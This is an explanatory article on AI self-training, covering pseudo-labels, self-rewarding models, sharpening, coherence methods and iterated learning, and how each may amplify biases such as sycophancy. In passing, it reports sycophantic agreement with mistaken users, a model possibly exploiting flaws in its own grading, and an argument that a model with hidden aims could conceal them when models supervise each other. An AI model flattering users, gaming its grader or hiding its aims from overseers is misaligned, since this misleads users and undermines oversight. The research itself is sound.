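# Self-modelling in AI systems, and whether training on their own errors corrects or entrenches their biases

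## What self-training and self-modelling mean

Self-training means training an AI model on its own outputs, or on rewards computed from its own judgements. Developers use it because human examples and ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and because ratings are less informative once a model performs about as well as its raters. A self-model is whatever in a system lets it predict or describe its own behaviour, errors or internal states. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

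Whether self-training corrects a model's fault or makes it worse depends on how the developer builds the procedure and on what information the model has about its own faults. Suppose a chat model agrees with its users too often, a habit researchers call sycophancy. When a user mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz, the model usually goes along. Its developer can't afford human raters, so the developer has the model answer ten thousand prompts several times each, has the same model grade the answers, and trains it on the ones with the highest grades. If the model also favours agreement when it grades, the flattering answers will get the highest grades and the habit should grow. The habit should weaken if the model can spot the error about Sydney when grading, because it will then grade the accurate answers higher.

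### The steps of the loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-improving system into acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model and refining its answers during use, with evaluation running alongside. Four steps are enough to trace a bias: the model produces answers, something judges or filters them, an update changes the model's weights, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

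*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly pure example of self-training. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers became a training pair, unless their grades tied. The first round produced 3,964 pairs, which were used to train a second model. The second model then produced 6,942 pairs in the same way, which were used to train a third.

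Errors can get in before grading starts. The prompts determine which habits the loop exercises. If no user in them holds a mistaken opinion, the training data won't directly train the model for or against flattery. And if all four answers name Sydney, even a perfect grader has no correct answer to choose.

Yuan and colleagues had the model grade every answer three times and averaged the scores, because the grades varied between attempts. Averaging reduces that variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. The wording of the grading prompt also matters. With the prompt that Yuan and colleagues chose, an early version of their model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs of answers, compared with 26.6% with another published five-point prompt.

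The update uses these judgements to change the model's weights, usually by one of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a set of example responses. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, scores each with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the common version with human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that is fitted to people's preferences and then frozen. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Yuan and colleagues used, trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

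All three methods can teach a model features that nobody meant to teach. DPO, for instance, strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 over the three models in the experiment. The grading prompt lists conciseness as a virtue but also rewards comprehensive answers. Yuan and colleagues note that length may account for part of the improvement they measured, since longer answers tend to get better marks. They leave open whether the model had begun to exploit flaws in its own grading.

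A self-reward can also be much simpler than a grade. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. More probable answers earn higher rewards, so an answer that flatters the user earns a high reward whenever the model was already inclined to give it.

When self-training is repeated, each round changes the model that writes and grades the next round's data, so an error that the grading misses is trained into that model. Repeated training on a model's own text can also make its output lose rare content and, later, quality, which researchers call model collapse. Some designs limit how errors carry over by restarting from the original model in every round and keeping only the data.

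### Bias and noise

Suppose a model is asked whether a certain large number is prime, and it answers correctly in 60% of samples. Asking 11 times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of being right to about 75%, and asking 101 times raises it to about 98%. These errors are noise, meaning that they vary from sample to sample, so a majority vote over many samples removes most of them.

If the model agrees with the user who believes the answer is Sydney in 60% of samples, majority voting favours the wrong answer. A majority of 11 samples picks Sydney about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. If the model treats other users' mistakes in the same way, its errors are a bias, because they lean the same way across many cases. Taking more samples then makes the wrong answer look more secure. A developer who uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label,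 meaning that they treat it as correct, will then train the model on "Sydney".

Both questions produce the same 60–40 split, so the developer needs something other than a vote count, such as an atlas, to determine which one is safe to train on. An outside check is information that does not come from the model in training, such as a reference answer, a test that a program must pass, or a human label.

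The distinction between noise and bias also matters when choosing between human and machine graders. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy with little bias, and calls AI feedback the opposite, "low-noise, high-bias". A machine grader applies its standards consistently, even when they are flawed. But this description understates the bias in human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The paper attributes this to the human raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not have removed that bias.

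### Four things called a self-model

If a model had information about its own faults, it might steer self-training away from them. When researchers discuss this kind of self-knowledge, they may mean any of at least four abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

**Confidence in one answer** is a number attached to a single output. It can be the probability the model assigns to that output, the share of samples that agree with it, or a percentage the model states when asked. Most self-training loops filter outputs by a number like this. The sycophantic model may well have high confidence in "Sydney", because the habit that produces the answer also makes the samples agree.

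**Locating an error** means pointing to the sentence or step that is wrong in an answer. Bai and colleagues had a model attempt this by criticising its own harmful replies before rewriting them. They found many of the criticisms inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. For their larger models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked about as well. So an answer that improves after self-criticism is weak evidence that the model located the error.

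**Knowledge of a general tendency** covers many cases. The sycophantic model would have it if it could report that it gives way to mistaken users, and roughly how often. But it might report this only because its training text describes chat models that way, and it might still miss the fault in the answer it has just written. Researchers can test the report by comparing it with the measured rate.

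**Access to internal states** is the most demanding of the four. The model's report must depend on the process that generated the answer, which an outside observer would have to guess from behaviour. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a report could fail to meet this requirement. A model could select an answer immediately, in a biased way, and then write unbiased reasoning to justify it, so someone reading the reasoning would not see the bias.

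### What counts as correcting or entrenching

The sycophantic model's bias is the increase in its wrong answers when a user's mistaken opinion is attached to the same factual questions. Training corrects the bias if this increase shrinks on new questions, scored against reference answers, and the model's answers to users who are right don't get worse. The second condition is needed because a model could also shrink the increase by contradicting every user.

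Training entrenches the bias if the gap grows, or if the gap stays the same but takes more counterexamples to remove than before. This second kind of entrenchment is easy to miss, because detecting it requires training the model further and counting the counterexamples needed.

Overall accuracy can hide either kind. Imagine a test of 100 questions, in 20 of which the user states a mistaken opinion. Before training, the model gets 60 of the 80 plain questions and 8 of the other 20 right, for a score of 68. After training, it gets 72 and 4 right, for a score of 76. The overall score has improved because the error rate on plain questions fell from 25% to 10%, but the error rate on the other 20 rose from 60% to 80%. The gap between the two rates has therefore doubled, from 35 to 70 percentage points.

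The training loop in Yuan and colleagues' experiment improved the grader by one measure, since its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for the first model to 81.7% for the third. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts blind and preferred those from the later models. But the loop more than doubled the length of the answers, and an average over all prompts cannot show whether a narrower bias grew as well.

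### From pseudo-labels to self-rewarding models

Self-training is much older than language models. In *Self-Training*, a survey of its use in classification, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) count it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. The oldest algorithm they list is Scudder's, from the 1960s. In the basic procedure, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples it is most confident about, adds these to the training set and learns again. If it instead labelled every example at once and retrained on the result, its performance would not change. Amini and colleagues warn that a small labelled sample can bias the confidence measure used to select examples. Mistaken pseudo-labels then lead to further mistakes, which they call snowball effects.

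*Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) describes self-training as relatively popular in language processing, with successes in parsing and machine translation, despite little theoretical support. Lee (2013) then applied it to deep neural networks in *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats as the starting point for most later techniques in its field. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%. They also made the network's predictions on unlabelled images much more certain. Lee thought this added certainty was why the method works, assuming that different classes form well-separated clusters, but it does harm when a pseudo-label is wrong.

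Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied that harm directly in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They use "confirmation bias" to mean that a network fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels, becoming more confident in the errors and more resistant to change. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, lowers the network's confidence, and it reduced the error rate to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, blending was not enough, and the error rate was 32.10%. A batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so they guaranteed a minimum number in every batch to give the network a regular outside check.

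STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applies this loop to a language model's reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the procedure keeps only the reasoning that ends in the known correct answer. Questions the model gets wrong would provide no training data, so a second pass gives the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Each round starts from the original model and fine-tunes it on the reasoning that was kept. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, STaR raised a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, level with a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

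STaR's outside check covers only the final answer. With five options, a random guess passes one time in five, whatever reasoning came with it. Zelikman and colleagues warn in an appendix that if a bias helps solve the dataset, their method will amplify it. They add that giving the model the answer makes this worse, because it draws out biased reasoning the model might not have reached on its own. In the few examples they report, the model ignored a person's gender where it was irrelevant, but they ask for a much fuller study.

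Constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. After criticising and rewriting its own replies, the model compared pairs of replies to harmful prompts according to written principles. These comparisons trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the ten or so principles and the harmful prompts, and human labels still covered helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained with human labels for harm.

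The 2023 LessWrong post *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argues that training a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing faults, whether of competence or of alignment with what people want. In the worst case it describes, a model with aims of its own would have more opportunity to hide them, because models would also be doing the supervising. It favours having models write criticisms and a person make the final judgement. The post offers a possible mechanism but no measurements of its own, and it concedes that recent experiments had found "more benefit than harm", which was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. But those experiments mostly tested whether outputs had improved overall, and as the 100-question example shows, a bias can grow while the overall score goes up.

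Quintin Pope and two colleagues gave a specific example of this worry on the Alignment Forum. Suppose a model slightly biased against some group cleans its successor's training data by removing texts it finds "factually implausible". It will tend to remove favourable texts about that group and keep hostile ones, and the successor will learn from what is left. The same could happen with a mild political preference or a favoured writing style. Each removal might look defensible on its own, which would make the drift hard to catch with spot checks.

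The self-rewarding models of 2024 let the grader change along with the model it grades. Their gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responded by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. Research has since grown very quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, of which 340 concern training loops of this kind. They rank the signals used in these loops, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated improvement follows the ranking. Self-training works where something can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where nothing can. The median paper in their survey was only months old. Any gain at the bottom of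 the ranking still needs explaining, since a model that grades its own work has no more information than it had when it wrote the answers.

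## Theory of why a model can gain from its own judgement

According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Training a model on its own answers is a kind of processing, so the inequality gives a formal reason to ask how self-training can help.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains by arguing that a model can hold knowledge that is hard to extract. The model's weights fix a probability for every possible answer, but because the model writes one word or word fragment at a time, it can miss the most probable answer. Self-training makes the model more likely to produce that answer.

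Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 60% of the time and with "Let" 40% of the time. After "First" it has six equally likely ways to finish, so each of those answers has a probability of 10%. After "Let" it finishes the same way nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it will start with "First" and miss its most probable answer. Checking every path is feasible for two steps, but not for the hundreds of steps in a real answer. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient method always works. The model can easily compute the probability of an answer that is already written.

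### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers with the highest self-reward. Most of their theory uses the log-probability reward from the previous section:

r(y|x) = log π₀(y|x)

Here π₀ is the original model, x is the prompt and y is the answer. One way to sharpen the model is to sample N answers to each prompt, keep the likeliest, and fine-tune on those. Another is reinforcement learning, which looks for the new model π that maximises

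average r(y|x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y|x)/β)

With the log-probability reward, the right-hand side becomes π₀(y|x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. The best policy's probabilities are therefore the original ones raised to this power and rescaled to sum to one. For example, the sycophantic model answers "Sydney" in 60% of samples and "Canberra" in 40%. "Sydney" rises to 69% when β = 1 (a power of 2) and to 88% when β = 1/4 (a power of 5). A model that was right 60% of the time would improve by the same amounts, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

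Sampling only works if the most likely answer is among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*|x), where π₀(y*|x) is the probability that the original model gives its most likely answer, y*, to prompt x. The coefficient is 2 if this probability is one half on every prompt, and 1,000 if it is one in a thousand. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N sampled answers comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning can sometimes need fewer samples than the limit by exploring answers that the original model would rarely produce.

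These guarantees are about reaching the likeliest answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this answer is also a good one, and they test the assumption. They had seven models write up to 50 answers per question and kept the likeliest. This did better than ordinary sampling for every model and task they tried, but only sometimes did better than always picking the likeliest next word. They then fine-tuned models on the selected answers, choosing models and tasks where selection had looked promising. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% in relative terms on a set of hard mathematics problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

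Selection sometimes made results worse. In some cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to mean much. In others the self-reward introduced a bias toward short answers, because a short answer tends to have a higher total probability than a long one. GPT-3.5 ended up with short answers that skipped the reasoning it needed.

### The generation-verification gap

To find out whether a model's judgement is worth training on, a researcher can filter its answers with that judgement and see whether the survivors are better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a definition. Let J(f) be the average true score of the answers from model f. A grader g gives each answer a weight w, for instance 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution, f[w], and the generation-verification gap is

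gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the most that one round of self-training can be expected to add, apart from side effects such as learning the required answer format. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between the weight and the true score, divided by the average weight. So filtering helps when the grader tends to give higher weights to the better answers among those the model writes.

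Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its grader passes 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. About 52% of the answers that pass are right, so the gap between accuracy after and before filtering is about 12 percentage points. Now suppose the grader is biased toward flattery and passes 50% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Only about 29% of the answers that pass are right, a gap of about −11 points. The same grader can improve accuracy on some prompts and reduce it on others, so the average gap can be positive even when filtering makes the answers to some prompts worse.

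Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. With some grading methods, this gap grew steadily with the computing power used for pretraining. The smallest models mostly had no positive gap.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than a percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because recognising a correct fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 9%, but filtering added 17 points. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but smaller models in the family gained almost nothing because they couldn't carry out the check.

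A model's own judgement is more likely to help with sycophancy than with missing knowledge, because a model that agrees Sydney is Australia's capital may well answer "Canberra" when nobody has suggested Sydney. This knowledge is more likely to affect the grade if the developer removes the user's opinion from the grading prompt, since the model can also be sycophantic when grading. The gap for this bias therefore depends partly on what the grading prompt includes.

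Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both larger and smaller models. The models' answers also became less varied. The chance that at least one of many attempts at a question was correct fell from round to round, even as the accuracy of single attempts rose. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones.

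### Ten questions and a majority vote

A small example shows how this can happen. A developer has ten yes-or-no questions. In each round, the model answers each question three times, and the developer retrains it towards the majority answer. If the model is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

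We assume that training makes this the model's new chance of being right, and that training on one question does not affect the others. The model starts with a 60% chance of being right on seven questions and a 40% chance on the other three.

| Round | Seven questions | Three questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 58.6% |
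| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 69.9% |

Mean accuracy rises in every round and approaches 70%, while the model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer to three questions.

The three errors also become harder to fix. At the start, 50 samples on one of these questions would almost certainly include a right answer, which an outside check could pick out and reward. After six rounds, the chance that 50 samples include a right answer is about 11%.

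The vote pushes accuracy on each question further from 50%, whether it starts above or below. Overall accuracy improves here only because seven of the ten questions start above 50%. With three questions at 60% and seven at 40%, the same procedure would lower accuracy from 46% towards 30%. Sharpening with the log-probability reward has the same effect on yes-or-no questions, but at a different speed.

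Researchers have trained language models on majority-vote rewards. Unlike in this example, a real model's answers are connected, so its right answers could help correct its wrong ones.

### Coherence across questions

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a training method on these connections, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). The model has to label a set of claims as true or false, with no answer key. A claim might be that a particular solution to a maths problem is correct. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

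score = α · Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels, which is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true. Without this penalty, the search can end up giving every claim the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

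The search starts from a few claims, typically eight, with random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled claims, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if the score falls, though this is less likely for larger drops and later in the search. Because the search can relabel claims, it can undo early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started it with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

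Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the ICM labels. The models reached 77.0% accuracy on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% when trained on correct labels. On a test of which reply is more helpful and harmless, training on ICM labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

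Two of their other experiments help show where the gains come from. In one, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. It can bring out a concept the model already has, but it can't guess an arbitrary preference. In the other, prompting a model with ICM's labels worked better than prompting it with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. That makes them easy to learn from, but it also means the errors are likely to follow the model's biases.

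Some of the benefit may come from seeing examples at all, even wrongly labelled ones. On LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back in as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83–100%. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Increasing the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 improved results by roughly ten percentage points with correct labels, but by much less or not at all with the self-generated labels they tested. This fits the hidden-knowledge account, since a larger set of correct labels can teach a model things it didn't know.

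### What the theory of coherence guarantees

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a general theory of such methods. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

The probabilities come from a model called the prior, usually a pretrained language model. If those probabilities are consistent with one another, the order of the questions doesn't matter, and the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Real language models' probabilities are only approximately consistent. ICM's score is similar, but each answer's probability depends on all the other answers instead of only the earlier ones.

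In their example, the questions are which sauce people put on burgers and which they put on fries. The prior gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise is therefore the least popular choice for either food on its own, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. So coherence can overturn the answer that a model prefers on each question alone, which a majority vote can't do. If the model calls Sydney the capital of Australia but puts the parliament and the government in Canberra, the search can make the answers more coherent by changing the first one.

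Coherence also measures compression. An efficient code needs about −log₂ P bits to record something with probability P, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. This is called description-length regularization, and Qiu and colleagues prove that maximising coherence minimises exactly this penalty. The method they analyse starts with N correct labels and chooses the answers that best combine accuracy on those labels with a short description under the prior.

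Their main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which prior to use. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

average accuracy under Q − √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N) − a penalty that grows with KL(Q ‖ P)

P is the prior and Q is a reference distribution over complete sets of answers. If Q is the distribution that the true answers come from, the bound is highest when the prior is as close to it as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. (The published formula adds the entropy of Q where the algebra in the proof requires subtracting it. This entropy doesn't depend on the prior, so the conclusion survives.)

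This result is weaker than it may sound. It identifies the prior with the best guaranteed minimum, and Qiu and colleagues stress that a method with the best minimum can still lose to others on typical problems. They haven't compared coherence with other forms of regularization in experiments. The proof also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 50 bits, log₂(1/δ) has to be something like 500, and the square root is then larger than 1 unless the developer has more than 1,000 correct labels. With fewer labels, the proof guarantees only that accuracy is above some negative number, which is true of any method.

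ICM starts without correct labels, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect when the prior has already learned from correct examples. They give a heuristic argument but no proof.

Whether coherence leads to truth then depends on the prior. A set of answers could be coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has been trained on enough facts to make most such theories improbable. They say the prior needn't be right about everything, as long as the true set of answers is more coherent than the average set drawn from it. But the true set can meet that condition without being the most coherent. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 40% to one false set of answers and 35% to the true set, and spreads the rest thinly over many others. The true set is easily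 more coherent than average, but a search for the most coherent set still returns the false one.

A claim can also match the training text without being true. When many people repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their writing well will rate the mistake as coherent. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such methods would bring out superhuman knowledge. Further training can change the prior. Qiu and colleagues compared coherence scores with public ratings of eight models' quality. As the prior got larger, agreement with the ratings improved more when the prior was a purely pretrained model than when developers had also trained it on human preferences.

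### When the bias is coherent

An error about one capital city conflicts with many other things a model has learned, but a habit such as agreeing with the user is a simple rule that fits every question. If a developer wants labels for 100 claims, each shown with a user's opinion, labels that always follow the user form a pattern the model may learn. It could then predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.99. If the labels follow the truth instead, the typical probability might be 0.9, because some claims are hard. The total mutual predictability is then about −1.5 bits for the flattering labels and −15.2 bits for the true ones. The flattering labels therefore score higher, and they don't contradict one another.

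Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a version of this for an earlier method, contrast-consistent search. That method looks inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, on the theory that knowledge of the truth would behave this way. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition, and in their experiments such methods seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent. Wen and colleagues designed mutual predictability partly to address this problem by requiring more than logical consistency, but a bias can also be predictable, as the 100 claims show.

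*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features unrelated to correctness can mislead these methods. It used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and gave a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution. In others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Because the feature was unrelated to correctness, a method that tracked the truth should not have been affected by it. Performance fell most for the features most salient to the model, including the character's agreement.

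Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern in more natural data. When political statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods picked up the leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. With online comments, the methods picked up toxicity when the prompt asked about something else. Because ICM takes a lot of compute, they instead fed predictions back in as examples, which had produced similarly accurate labels in their earlier work. ICM might do better, but there is no obvious way to use its score to distinguish a salient bias from the truth. Combining several methods, or adding correct labels from easier tasks, helped only partly.

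Coherence can even spread a tendency to questions where it was absent. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as one from a person who had just lost their job. The model rewrote its answers over 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The twelve science answers drifted towards the style of the four emotional ones, until the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". This example concerns style rather than accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues call it lightly cherry-picked. Two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results.

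Making a model's answers coherent is most likely to remove an error that conflicts with its other answers, and least likely to remove one that shapes them. A developer can sometimes make an error of the second kind produce conflicts too. If the model tends to agree with the user, for example, they could include each question twice, once with a user who favours Sydney and once with a user who favours Canberra, and require the same answer both times. Agreeing with the user would then cause a contradiction on every pair. This method needs no answer key, but the developer has to suspect the bias in order to write the pairs. The pairs also wouldn't correct a model that answers "Sydney" whoever is asking.

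## Theory of what repeated training on a model's own output converges to

A self-training loop, in which each model learns from the previous model's text, can keep going, whereas a search for coherent labels ends when it finds a good set. After many rounds, the loop's output may depend very little on the original data. A bias could grow, the output could become less varied, or both could happen. Separate theories deal with these two problems, and a remedy for one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

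### Iterated learning

The theory of growing bias comes from research on how languages change. People learn their language from others who learned it the same way, so how each generation learns affects what the next one hears. Researchers call this iterated learning and model it as a chain. The first learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the second learner, who does the same for the third.

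Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it has a posterior:

P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h) · P(h)

Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. A pretrained language model also has a prior in this sense, because it needs far fewer examples to pick up some habits than to pick up others.

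The theorem concerns a chain of learners, each learning from the previous one's output, who share a prior and choose a hypothesis by sampling from their posterior. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis converges to the prior probability of that hypothesis. The data that started the chain have no lasting influence. The amount of data each learner sees affects the speed of convergence but not the result.

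Suppose the developer of the sycophantic model trains a fresh copy in every round on the previous copy's replies to mistaken users. Each copy can learn either to agree with the user (rule A) or to correct them (rule B), and starts with a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. For simplicity, each copy sees only one reply, and 10% of the time a copy that has learned one rule produces a reply that fits the other.

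A copy that sees an agreeing reply gives rule A a posterior of

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.955

and a copy that sees a correcting reply gives it

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.206

If the previous copy had rule A, the next one sees an agreeing reply 90% of the time, so the chance that it also learns A is 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.88. If the previous copy had rule B, the chance that the next one learns A is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.28. Applying these two numbers repeatedly gives the chance that a later copy has rule A:

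| Rounds after the first copy | First copy had A | First copy had B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 69.6% |

In the long run, another round of training leaves the share x of copies with rule A unchanged, so x = 0.88x + 0.28(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7.

The general proof starts with a learner whose hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. That hypothesis and the data it produces are then a draw from the joint distribution of hypotheses and data. The next learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior given the same data, which gives another draw from the same joint distribution, so its hypothesis also follows the prior. Chains that start from a different distribution also converge to the prior, provided that any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other. The example would not meet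 this condition if replies never misled, because every copy would then repeat the first copy's rule.

Cleaner data only delay the result. When replies mislead 1% of the time, the distance to 70% halves about every 14 rounds, compared with every 1.4 rounds in the table. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes how to avoid this result by making each generation's training session slightly longer than the last, so that there is enough evidence to counter the prior.

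According to the theorem, the loop can increase or reduce a bias, depending on the starting data. If the developer's starting data had brought flattery down to 20%, the loop would raise it back to 70%, whereas if the starting data were 90% flattery, the loop would reduce it.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior. For these learners, the details of the data matter much more. In the example, such a copy learns A from an agreeing reply and B from a correcting one. It therefore keeps its predecessor's rule 90% of the time, whichever rule that was, so the chain settles at 50% and the prior has no effect. But if replies were misleading more than 30% of the time, a single correcting reply would not outweigh the prior, and every copy would learn A.

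Examples that don't distinguish between the hypotheses also have a large effect. When a user is right, a copy that agrees with users and a copy that corrects mistakes give the same reply. A learner that sees only this reply falls back on its prior and picks A. If half of the conversations are like this, and the rest mislead the learner 10% of the time, the chain settles at choosing A about 92% of the time. Any prior for A between 50% and 90% gives the same result, so even a slight initial preference becomes a strong one. Learners that sample a hypothesis instead of picking the most probable one would still settle at the prior.

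The outcome therefore depends on which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be read as picking the most probable hypothesis, which suggests amplification beyond the prior. But their result for samplers also covers the data produced by learners who average over all hypotheses, and a language model that spreads its probability over several kinds of answer looks more like such a learner.

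### From Bayesian learners to language models

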